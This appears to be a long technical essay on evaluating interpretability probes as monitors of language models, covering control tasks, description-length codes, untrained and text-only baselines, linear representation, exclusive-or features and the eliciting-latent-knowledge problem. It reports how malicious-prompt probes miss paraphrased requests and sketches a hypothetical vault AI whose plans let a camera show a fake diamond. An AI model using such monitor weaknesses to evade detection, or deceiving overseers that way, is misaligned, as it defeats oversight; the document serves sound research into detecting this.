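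In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on seven open-weight models to detect whether a short text involves ambition, investigation, democracy or envy. When they randomised the training labels and tested on the true ones, accuracy dropped to about 50%, which they took as evidence that the probes were not learning the concepts themselves. But a probe as large as a language model would also score about 50% after training on random labels. Shuffling the labels can reveal a mistake in the experiment, such as test labels leaking into training, but not how much a probe can learn. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same kind of shuffle more modestly, to check that labels and activations are associated at all.

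Abdelwahab and colleagues also ran a second, more informative control. They compressed each activation to a few dozen numbers before training the probe, which left it few weights to adjust. At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, a probe with 80 parameters detected ambition with 80% accuracy, and one with all 4,096 reached 91%. Compression also discards information that the model had stored, so the 11-point difference doesn't isolate the probe's contribution. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that there is no sharp line between probe and representation, and that some of the accuracy may come from the probe.

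### Description length

Selectivity depends heavily on a probe's settings, as the two networks in the table show. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In its setup, Alice has the activations and labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

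In their online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any help from a probe, at a cost of $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those labels. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, in which a label that the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with blocks of roughly doubling size. Let $B_i$ be the $i$-th of $S$ blocks, $q_i$ the probe trained on all labels up to the end of that block, and $h_j$ the activation that belongs to label $y_j$. The total is

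$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{i=2}^{S} \, \sum_{j \in B_i} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{i-1}(y_j \mid h_j)}.$$

A probe that needs many examples predicts badly in the early blocks, and Alice pays for this even if the final accuracy is excellent.

Voita and Titov applied the code to Hewitt and Liang's task, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy was only modestly higher for real parts of speech than for random tags (97.5% against 91.9%), but the code for the random tags was more than five times as long (515 kilobits against 96). On the embedding layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was still longer (302 kilobits against 173). Across ten probe settings on that layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags in eight, but their code was never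 shorter.

They also tried a code that counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and prunes units that take more bits to describe than they save. For probes on the model's first layer, pruning shrank the two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units on the real task, but only to 272 and 260 on the control. The two codes agreed closely, so a task that takes few examples to learn also seems to need only a small probe. The online code is easier to use because it requires no assumptions about how many bits a weight takes. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) similarly recommends it for analysing the fine-tuning of whole networks, because the number of parameters is a poor guide to a network's effective complexity.

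### Accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argued that neither accuracy nor simplicity is a sensible goal by itself. They trained many probes on each representation and plotted accuracy against complexity, which they measured in several ways, including how well a probe could memorise shuffled labels in its own training data. Each representation's Pareto frontier is the set of probes that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity.

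The frontiers showed a problem with preferring simple probes. One baseline was a one-hot encoding, which identifies the word and contains nothing else. When Pimentel and colleagues forced the weights of linear probes to be small, this baseline appeared to encode more about parts of speech than BERT did. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, BERT did worse than word-only representations at every level of complexity by that measure. The researchers called such a conclusion nonsensical and attributed it to the task. A lookup table built from the training labels already gets 86% of English parts of speech right, so context can add little.

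The next task was dependency parsing, in which the probe must work out how all the words in a sentence depend on one another. In English, BERT's frontier now enclosed an area of 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText, the best word-only baseline. Marathi was an exception, with fastText slightly ahead. Someone who insists on a simple probe when designing a monitor faces the same risk, because a simple probe is more likely to pick up whatever shortcut the dataset offers.

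### Untrained networks and early layers

Another way to isolate the probe's contribution is to keep the labels and replace the model with an untrained copy. A probe can still score well on such a copy. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% on an untrained network stacked on ELMo's word vectors, less than a percentage point below its accuracy on ELMo's trained first layer. Random layers scramble the word vectors but preserve information about which words were present.

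*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) The researcher reinitialises the model $B$ times, trains a probe on each copy, and computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random copies on which the probe does at least as well}\}}{B+1}.$$

In a test with 100 copies of BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model, but they could not be distinguished at any layer from probes on untrained copies. Probes for parts of speech could be distinguished from those on untrained copies only at the middle layers.

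Truth is harder to detect from the words alone. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that four kinds of probe, trained to separate true from false statements about animals, had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on a Llama-3.1-8B with randomised weights. With the pretrained weights, all four reached 1.0. The probes therefore didn't do the whole task themselves, but the trained model could have contributed anything from a finished judgement to a few useful features.

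Probing early layers is a comparison that takes less compute, and it shows what a probe can do before the model has done much processing. Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the words in a short text, before any transformer processing, and a linear probe on this average detected ambition with 87% accuracy. Vocabulary alone was therefore enough for most of the performance on short texts. On 32-sentence stories in which ambition came and went, a running average stopped tracking it, while probes on the latest word's activation continued to track it. Because the baseline's strength depended on text length, baselines for a monitor of long agent transcripts should be measured on long transcripts.

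### Classifiers that see only the words

A text-only baseline does the task without the model. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used one to examine probes that detect malicious prompts. They trained each probe on the last token's final-layer activation, with malicious prompts from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. On new prompts from the same two datasets, the probes' accuracy exceeded 98% for models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short word sequences, scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%.

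The probes failed on other datasets. The probe on Llama-3.1-70B caught 13.0% or 0.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, depending on its training data. To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B still classed 79.4% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts as malicious. After GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts, the probe correctly classed 96.0% as harmless. The probes also wrongly flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process.

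Wang and colleagues concluded that the probes had learned trigger words and the typical phrasing of malicious instructions. The results on cleaned prompts and the false alarms support this well. The paraphrasing result is weaker evidence, because the probes also classed most malicious prompts from unfamiliar datasets as harmless. They may have missed the paraphrased prompts only because those prompts were unfamiliar.

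Too much capacity doesn't explain the failure. On Gemma-3-4b, probes ranging from logistic regression to a network with 100 hidden units all scored 99.0% on the original data and roughly 23–30% on the cleaned prompts. The models also had the relevant knowledge, since they correctly classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in each dataset when asked directly. The probes could fit the training data without using that knowledge. A control task would probably not detect this problem, because phrasing is a real feature of the activations and a probe can read it without memorising anything.

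Other probes do better against such baselines. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a classifier based on weighted word counts did significantly worse than an attention-based probe when both were trained on synthetic conversations and tested on other datasets. The margin was smaller in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), where a word-count classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probes on Gemma-3-12B. But the classifier reached 0.97 on one of the two datasets, which left the probe almost no room to do better, so a near tie there can't establish whether the probe was using the words.

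David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, followed up on the malicious-prompt result by testing every probe on datasets it wasn't trained on. They added a line after the user's message asking the model to classify the message, and read the activation there. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised AUROC by 3.8 points when the line named the classes "malicious" and "benign", and 3.6 points when it named them "A" and "B". Adding an unrelated sentence instead made almost no difference. The gain therefore didn't depend on attack vocabulary in the added line, though David and Fomin don't claim that their probes read harmfulness itself.

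### Memorising and composing

A probe can have high selectivity, meaning it does the task well but can't memorise random labels, and still work out the answer itself. It might combine two facts the model stores separately, which takes very little memory. Barez and colleagues overlook this case when they write that high selectivity shows a probe succeeded because the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

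Hewitt and Liang saw a possible case of this in 2019. Their large network often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. They hypothesised that the network, rather than ELMo, had combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a proper noun.

The two-bit example shows how a probe can do this and still pass a control task. Suppose we have ten transcripts from each of 1,000 scenario templates. The model stores only $a$ (what the document says about the file) and $b$ (what the reply says), and the two-unit network detects every mismatch. For the control task, each template gets a random label. The probe receives only four distinct inputs, so it can't distinguish the templates, and its control accuracy is about 50%. Its selectivity is about 50 points, the most that a balanced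 yes-or-no task normally allows. The selectivity would be the same if the model had already computed the mismatch.

Description length does slightly better, but not by enough to be useful. A simple learner can tally the labels seen with each input pattern and predict a label with probability $(\text{times seen}+1)/(\text{total}+2)$. If a pattern always has the same label, encoding the labels of its $m$ examples takes $\log_2(m+1)$ bits.

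| What the learner has to do | Patterns | Cost of 10,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read a stored mismatch | 2, with 5,000 examples each | $2\log_2 5001 \approx 25$ bits |
| Compare $a$ with $b$ | 4, with 2,500 examples each | $4\log_2 2501 \approx 45$ bits |
| Memorise a random label per template | 1,000, with 10 examples each | $1000\log_2 11 \approx 3{,}459$ bits |

Composing takes 20 bits more than reading, and memorising takes over 3,400 more. A real probe must also find the directions in which the model stores $a$ and $b$, and the bits needed for that would probably make a difference of 20 bits hard to detect.

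The other two baselines don't help either, because the probe would beat both even if the model hadn't represented the contradiction. An untrained network wouldn't have extracted from a long document whether the file exists, so the probe would fail on its activations and succeed on the trained model's. A classifier that only counts words can't reliably match a claim in the reply with the relevant line of the document.

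A linear probe needs only one added multiplication to make this comparison, as the example of the model that stores $ab$ showed. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested probes that add a single product of two linear scores to an ordinary linear probe, which roughly triples the number of weights. On a task about agreement between tokens, these probes beat linear ones by 16.8 to 20.0 AUROC points across several sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. One explanation is that the models stored the relevant facts about each token and the probe compared them. Because such a probe is far smaller than the 1,000-unit network that did well on random tags, a test of memorisation would be unlikely to reveal that the probe was making the comparison itself.

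### A control task for a deception probe

It is still worth checking a deception probe for memorisation, because deception datasets often contain many variations on a limited number of scenarios. Suppose a researcher writes 500 templates, such as an agent reporting on a failed test suite or a seller describing a faulty car, and fills in each one 20 times with different names, numbers and wording. For the control task, the researcher tosses a coin once per template and uses the result to label all 20 transcripts, whether the model's replies are honest or deceptive. The researcher then trains the same probe on 15 transcripts from each template and tests it on the other five.

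High accuracy on the coin tosses would mean that the probe can identify a template and reproduce its label. Even a linear probe might do this. With $d$ inputs, it can fit any labelling of $d+1$ points in general position, so a probe with 4,096 inputs could easily fit the labels of 500 templates if transcripts from the same template have similar activations. The researcher could make memorising harder by writing more templates or compressing the activations first.

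Recall can inflate the real score when the share of deceptive replies differs between templates. If half the replies in every template are deceptive, knowing the template doesn't help. But if 90% are deceptive in half of the templates and 10% in the rest, recall alone gives an accuracy of 90%. The researcher can measure this effect by shuffling the real labels within each template, much as the chain-of-thought study did within each position. A probe that scores 93% on the real labels and 90% on the shuffled ones has detected little beyond which template each reply came from. Testing on new templates prevents recall, but then no probe can predict the coin tosses, so they no longer measure capacity.

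None of this would detect a probe that itself compares the test log with the agent's summary. Detecting that requires a control with an arbitrary comparison. The researcher could choose two facts that the model probably represents but has no obvious reason to compare, such as whether the log contains a failure and whether the user writes in British English, and train the probe to report when exactly one is true. If the probe succeeds, either it can make such comparisons itself or the model's layers happen to compute the product of the two facts' values, which makes the comparison easy. Either way, the same probe's success at detecting deception would be much weaker evidence that the model had represented the deception.

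## Why linear probes are trusted, and what linearity does not guarantee

Tests with random labels and untrained networks can reveal a probe that memorises, but they rarely reveal one that compares two facts itself. Many researchers avoid this problem by using only linear probes, which can't make the comparison in the two-bit example. This restriction does little harm if models store the properties that matter in a form that a linear probe can read.

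### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual reason to expect this is the linear representation hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022. It holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, write one version of it as

$$h = c + \sum_i x_i W_i,$$

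where $c$ is a constant, $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $x_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. If $W_1$ is the direction for French, then French text moves the activation along $W_1$ whatever the text is about.

Researchers who invoke the linear representation hypothesis often don't say how much of a model it covers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which every feature the network uses has a direction, from a weak one, in which some do. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but nothing can refute the weak one, because a defender can always reply that the exception wasn't one of the features it covers. The survey counts 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023, and many papers justify linear tools by assuming the hypothesis without testing it.

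Lee and colleagues propose a version that can fail. It fixes one model, one layer, one feature with labels $y(x)$, and one distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs. The model represents the feature linearly there if some weights $W$ and bias $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\text{loss}\left(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\right)\right] \leq \varepsilon$$

for a stated tolerance $\varepsilon$. Testing a linear probe on new transcripts measures exactly this. The hypothesis then becomes a separate claim for each property and layer, and evidence about the gender of nouns does little to support the same claim about deception.

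A feature can also have a direction without being readable. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, which is the sum above, from linear accessibility, which means that a linear readout recovers the feature. Suppose a model stores three yes-or-no features in a plane, along directions of length 1 that are 120° apart. The three directions sum to zero, so an activation with all three features present is identical to one with none, and no probe can distinguish them. But if at most two features are present together, a linear probe can detect the first feature, because the score along $W_1$ is at least 0.5 when that feature is present and at most 0 when it is absent.

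The main argument for linear probes is that the model's own layers read activations in the same way. A neuron in the next MLP computes something like $\max(0, w^\top h + b)$ (after a rescaling step), which is a linear probe with a cutoff at zero. Attention heads also begin by multiplying the activation by matrices. So if a linear probe can read a property, a single neuron in the next layer could read it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) suggests that this may be why linear representations arise. If only a neural-network probe can read the property, the model would have to do more work before any one neuron could respond to it. A linearly readable property is available to the model, but the model may not use it.

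Linear scores are also easier to trace. The activation is a sum of what each layer added, so the score is a sum as well:

$$w^\top h_\ell = w^\top h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(w^\top \text{Attn}_k + w^\top \text{MLP}_k\right).$$

A researcher can read off which layer contributed most to an alarm. A neural probe's score has no such breakdown.

Lee and colleagues point out that the main proofs of the hypothesis concern only the final layer, where the model multiplies its activation by one last matrix to score the possible next tokens. In experiments, however, linear probes tend to work best in the middle layers, and researchers have most often found non-linear representations in the final one. The survey lists this mismatch as an open problem. It also describes experiments in which relations were linear when their pairs often occurred together in the training data, such as country and capital,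 but not when their pairs rarely did, such as company and chief executive. This is a reason to be cautious about any property that seldom comes up in ordinary text.

### Features without a single direction

The clearest counterexample to the strong version comes from recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single state vector. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained such networks to repeat up to nine random symbols. The smallest networks, whose state has 48 or 64 numbers, give each symbol the same direction at every position and mark the position by the size of the vector. The decimal 0.53 stores two digits in much the same way. The first digit can be read from the number's size, but reading the second requires subtracting the first,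 which a linear probe can't do.

Csordás and colleagues confirmed this by editing the stored state to swap symbols and checking whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. In the 64-number network, edits based on a separate linear subspace for each position never worked, while edits based on the scaling scheme worked 87% of the time. In a 1,024-number network, the linear edits always worked. The smaller network may therefore use the non-linear scheme because it lacks space. Language models have thousands of dimensions but also far more to store, so it isn't obvious which of these networks they resemble.

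In language models, the best-known exceptions are circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the representations of the days of the week in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B lie in order around a circle. They gave models problems such as "Two days from Monday is", and Mistral 7B solved 31 out of 49. They fitted a probe that maps the activation for day number $\alpha$ to the point $(\cos 2\pi\alpha/7,\ \sin 2\pi\alpha/7)$, moved that point to another day's position, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

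A circle is a mild exception, because it lies in a plane. Engels and colleagues call the feature linear but not one-dimensional. Two linear readouts, one for each coordinate, recover the day. A single linear probe on the plane gives the day at angle $\theta$ a score of $R\cos(\theta - \varphi)$ plus a constant, so any threshold selects one unbroken arc. The probe can be set to detect Monday or to detect the weekend, but if the circle were all the model stored, it couldn't detect "Monday or Thursday", because those days aren't neighbours.

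Engels and colleagues also noticed that "very early on Tuesday" shifts the activation slightly towards Monday, which suggested that the circle tracks time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Clock times moved a day's point by at most 6.3°, although neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and irrelevant descriptions such as "very rainy" moved it by a similar amount. Pushing the activation halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. Time of day mostly had its own direction, nearly at right angles to the circle.

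Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle is better described as seven separate states. They caution that days are discrete and a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

### Othello and the choice of labels

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles and flip the opposing discs they enclose. The model received only the sequence of tiles played, not the state of the board, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal just 0.01% of the time.

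To test whether the model tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4%, not far below their 26.7% on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained model and over 25% on the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly.

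Nanda and colleagues kept the model and changed the labels. Their probes classified each tile as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. These are the best accuracies that they report at any layer:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Neural network | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

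The reason is the two-bit problem again. For an occupied tile, let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc is mine and $-1$ if it is yours, and let $t$ be $+1$ on Black's turn and $-1$ on White's. If black is $+1$ and white is $-1$, the disc's colour is $m \times t$. A linear probe can tell which tiles are empty, but it can't multiply $m$ by $t$, so it can do little better than guess the colours of the discs. About 53% of tiles in Li and colleagues' data are empty, so a probe that identified all of them and guessed the other tiles' colours at random would be right about 76% of the time, close to what the linear probes achieved.

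The neural probe supplied the missing multiplication. It succeeded on the trained model and failed on the random one, which was evidence that the model tracked the board, but not that it tracked black and white. Steering experiments also did little to reveal the difference. Li and colleagues changed the model's moves by adjusting its activations until the neural probe decoded a different board. When they changed a disc's colour this way, the predicted legal moves contained 0.12 errors per position. Nanda and colleagues simply added the "mine" or "yours" direction and got 0.10, compared with 2.72 without any edit.

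A badly chosen label can therefore make it seem that a more expressive probe is needed. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white are natural categories for a person watching Othello but not for a model that predicts moves for both sides in turn. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that, with the right labels, a linear probe works even on a one-layer Othello model. A similar problem could affect a lie detector. Whether "Paris is not in France" is true depends on whether Paris is in France and whether the sentence contains "not", so a probe for the sentence's truth may need to multiply these two features, while a probe for the claim without "not" doesn't.

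Relabelling features has no clear limit, though. Nanda and colleagues imagine a physics model that stores the square of the distance between two objects because Newton's law of gravity uses it. The stored value is a non-linear representation of distance but a linear representation of squared distance, and no fact about the model determines which description is right.

Neural probes also outperform linear ones on some current models. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, had two models navigate grid mazes and trained probes on their written reasoning to predict which of four directions each would choose. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.25. At the tokens selected as most relevant, neural probes reached 0.860 on GPT-OSS-20B and linear probes 0.800. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, neural probes reached 0.621 and linear probes 0.503. The neural probes may have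 read a non-linear feature of the planned move, or they may have combined simpler facts, such as where the goal lies and which way is blocked. If they combined simpler facts, training the probes on labels other than the chosen direction might close the gap.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

A linear probe is limited in which functions it can compute, but with thousands of inputs it is still very flexible. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling $N$ points with 0 and 1 a linear classifier can reproduce. With $d$ inputs and a bias, the answer is

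$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{N-1}{k},$$

provided that the points are in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line. The formula follows from adding one point at a time. Every labelling that the classifier could already produce extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if the boundary can pass through the new point, and forcing the boundary through a point uses up one dimension. This gives $C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1)$.

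For the seven weekdays on their circle, $N=7$ and $d=2$, so the formula gives $2(1+6+15) = 44$ of the 128 possible labellings. These are the 42 unbroken arcs, plus "every day" and "no day".

For an activation of 8,192 numbers, the share of labellings that a linear probe can fit changes abruptly with the number of transcripts:

| Transcripts | Share of all labellings a linear probe can fit |
| --- | --- |
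| Up to 8,193 | All |
| 16,000 | 99.9% |
| 16,386 | Exactly half |
| 17,000 | About one in a million |

A researcher with 5,000 labelled transcripts will therefore find a linear probe that separates them perfectly, whatever the labels mean. With the 163,016 transcripts that Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled, a linear probe on one such activation could fit almost none of the possible labellings, so even a good fit to the training data would be some evidence that the activations are related to the labels.

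Perfect training accuracy doesn't imply good accuracy on new transcripts, so a careful researcher reports only accuracy on new transcripts. Even then, a flexible probe trained on a small dataset can give odd results. In one set of experiments, a researcher trained linear probes with 5,120 inputs each on 80% of a set of 3,000 true and false statements about cities. Some probes scored below 50% on the remaining statements. He suggested that they had learned accidents of the split. For example, if the full dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements about India but the training part has more true ones, then the test part has more false ones, and a probe that associates India with truth does worse than guessing on them.

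### Exclusive-or features

Those experiments come from *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post by the interpretability researcher Sam Marks (2024). Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had claimed that a language model that linearly represents two features $a$ and $b$ will tend to linearly represent their exclusive-or (true when exactly one of them is true) as well, even when the model has no apparent use for it. Marks thought the claim absurd and set out to refute it, but his experiments supported it.

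If the pattern is general, a linear probe for a mismatch could succeed on a model that never compares the two facts for any purpose, but the evidence for the pattern is uneven. One reader put the name Alice or Bob in front of Amazon product reviews and probed a different model for the exclusive-or of the name and the review's sentiment. Probes for the name and the sentiment were each over 90% accurate, but the probe for the exclusive-or reached at most 75%. A linear probe can reach 75% even if the model stores no exclusive-or, because predicting yes whenever either feature is present is right in three of the four cases. Another reader found that probes on Pythia-70M, a very small model, exceeded 75% only in the last layer at one stage of training.

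Readers of the post proposed two kinds of explanation. One is that models compute many combinations early in case a later layer needs them. The other is interference, in which a model stores $a$ slightly differently when $b$ is also present, perhaps because the same attention heads carry both. The activation is then

$$h = a\,u + b\,v + ab\,w,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the directions for the two features and $w$ is the small change when both are present. Unless $w$ is a combination of $u$ and $v$, a linear probe can weight $a$, $b$ and $ab$ separately and so recover the exclusive-or, just as in the earlier example of a model that stores the product. A single neuron can introduce the extra term. If it responds to both features and computes $\max(0, a+b-1)$, its output is exactly $ab$.

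Neuroscientists have studied the same effect in brains under the name mixed selectivity. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to a combination, such as a particular object during a particular kind of task, rather than to either one alone or to a simple sum of the two. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys performing a memory task and reported in 2013 that this mixing spread the neural responses over many dimensions, so a linear readout could draw many distinctions. The number of dimensions fell when the monkeys made mistakes.

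Thirteen yes-or-no facts have 8,192 possible combinations. Suppose a model's layers mixed the facts so thoroughly that the activations for these combinations were in general position in an 8,192-dimensional space. Cover's result implies that a linear probe could then answer every yes-or-no question about the thirteen facts, including questions whose answers the model never uses. Real models mix facts far less than this, but the more they mix them, the less a linear probe's success shows about which answers the model itself has computed.

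Marks also worried about how exclusive-or features affect probes for ordinary properties. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for $a$ on transcripts in which $b$ is always 0. On this data, $a$ and the exclusive-or of $a$ and $b$ are the same, so a probe for either one fits equally well, but on new transcripts with $b=1$ they are opposites.

The damage depends on how prominently the model stores each feature. Suppose it stores $a$ as a vector of length 1 and the exclusive-or as a perpendicular vector of length $s$. A standard probe with a penalty on large weights weights the two features in proportion to their lengths. The gap between its scores for $a=1$ and $a=0$ is then proportional to $1+s^2$ in training and $1-s^2$ when $b=1$. With $s=\tfrac{1}{2}$, the gap shrinks to 60% of its size in training, and with $s=1$ it disappears.

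*Compressed Computation* (2025) gives a reason to think that $s$ is usually small. In its toy model, a linear readout can recover both a plain feature and the exclusive-or, but going by the reported weights, the weight vector for the exclusive-or is about 2.4 times as long. A penalty on large weights therefore favours the plain feature. This would explain why linear probes often generalise, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe for a particular property will.

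### Changes of coordinates and polynomial probes

If we have no special reason to think linear probes read only what the model has computed, we need another justification for using them. Lee and Kondor look for one in a thought experiment. If two models give the same output for every input, a probe family should be able to detect the same properties in both, however differently the models arrange their activations.

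At the final layer, it is possible to say exactly how the arrangements can differ. The model computes a score for each possible next token as $\Lambda h$, where $\Lambda$ is a matrix. For any invertible matrix $B$,

$$(\Lambda B^{-1})(Bh) = \Lambda h,$$

so replacing every activation $h$ with $Bh$ and adjusting $\Lambda$ to match changes nothing that a user could observe. Lee and Kondor prove the converse. If two models have identical scores, and both the activations and the matrix make use of all $d$ dimensions, then an invertible matrix turns one model's activations into the other's. Where the scores also include biases, the activations can differ by a constant shift too. The general form is the affine map $h \mapsto Bh + t$.

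For every probe in a suitable family and every affine change of coordinates, the family must then also contain a probe that gives the same scores after the change. Linear probes meet this requirement because new weights and a new bias can compensate for $B$ and $t$, but probes built from a fixed selection of products of individual coordinates don't. When Lee and Kondor changed the coordinates under a probe limited to 50 such products, it did far worse than always guessing the average.

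Their theorem also requires the probe to be shallow, which they define to mean that its possible scores are the weighted sums of some finite list of functions. The only families of this kind that stay the same under every affine map are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. To see why, take a single coordinate $x$. A family that stays the same when $x$ is shifted can contain only polynomials, exponentials, sine waves and products of these. Stretching $x$ then rules out the exponentials, because a family with $e^x$ must also contain $e^{2x}$, $e^{3x}$ and so on, and no finite list can produce them all. It rules out sine waves for the same reason. Polynomials are allowed because shifting and stretching $x$ doesn't raise their degree. For example, $(2x+1)^2$ is still a quadratic.

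Linear probes are polynomials of degree 1. A degree-2 probe adds the product of every pair of inputs. With 8,192 inputs, that makes 33,566,721 weights in total, so Lee and Kondor mostly use a smaller version with one product of two linear scores.

The theorem is a weaker argument against neural probes than it appears. The family of networks with two hidden units is also unchanged by any affine map of the input, because the first layer can absorb the change. The theorem excludes this family only because its definition of "shallow" requires a set of weighted sums, and adding two such networks generally gives one with four hidden units. Attention-based probes are also excluded by this definition rather than by the symmetry, for a similar reason.

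The proof of the symmetry also applies only to the final layer, and monitors often read earlier ones. Lee and Kondor expect that the middle layers may have weaker or only approximate symmetries, which could allow richer probes. Yao and colleagues show that the symmetry depends on where a probe reads, even within one layer. Inside a standard attention head, transforming the query vectors by any invertible matrix and the key vectors by that matrix's inverse transpose changes neither the model's output nor the activations between layers.

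Yao and colleagues also point out that the usual penalty on large weights breaks the symmetry, even for linear probes. If a change of coordinates doubles the size of a feature, a probe needs only half the weight to read it, which cuts the penalty to a quarter. The protection against exclusive-or features relied on this penalty, so it depends on the scale at which a particular model stores those features. Another model with the same outputs could store them at a larger scale, and a probe trained on it could generalise worse.

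The theorem also doesn't determine what degree a probe needs. On synthetic tasks, Lee and Kondor found that a probe of degree $N-1$ did no better than chance and a probe of degree $N$ was almost perfect, for every $N$ from 2 to 8. The right degree depends on how many stored quantities the probe has to multiply together, and that number is usually what a researcher is trying to find out.

Lee and Kondor's test on subject–verb agreement shows what a higher-degree probe can add. A subject and verb agree when both are singular or both are plural. Lee and Kondor first trained 30 linear probes for each of the two words, then fitted a second probe to the 60 scores. On the smallest Pythia model, a linear second probe had an AUROC of 0.733, and adding one product term raised it to 0.901. On the largest, the increase was from 0.755 to 0.955. Probes that modeled interactions in the raw activations did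 much worse, so the gain depends on computing the 60 scores first.

Lee and Kondor paired subjects with verbs from different sentences so that probes couldn't exploit which sentence a word came from. The model never processed the two words together, so it can't have computed whether they agreed. It stored whether each word was singular or plural separately, and the probe compared them.

For a transcript-level property, that can be what an operator wants. Lee and Kondor also tried to detect replies that either comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, which is the exclusive-or of a risky prompt and a refusal. Given one score for the prompt's risk and one for refusal, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.906, and a probe with one product term reached 0.976.

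## Why the simplest successful detector may not read the model's beliefs

A simple probe has less capacity to compute the answer itself, but the simplest probe that works will read the model's own belief only if that is the simplest way to match the labels. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, described cases in which another way would be simpler.

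### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. The system uses a predictor, a model that takes the first part of a camera recording and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the recording. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of it. The predicted video would look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must have represented the theft or the screen somewhere in its activations.

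Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report such facts. Christiano and colleagues attach a reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions about the vault. (A probe is a reporter that answers a single question.) They train the reporter on cases in which people can be sure what happened, including clumsy tampering that anyone would notice, and ask whether it would also answer correctly when people can't tell.

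Two different reporters would fit the training data. The direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond's location and converts it into human terms. The human simulator extracts only the actions and the video from the activations, then works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

| Case | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
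| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes |
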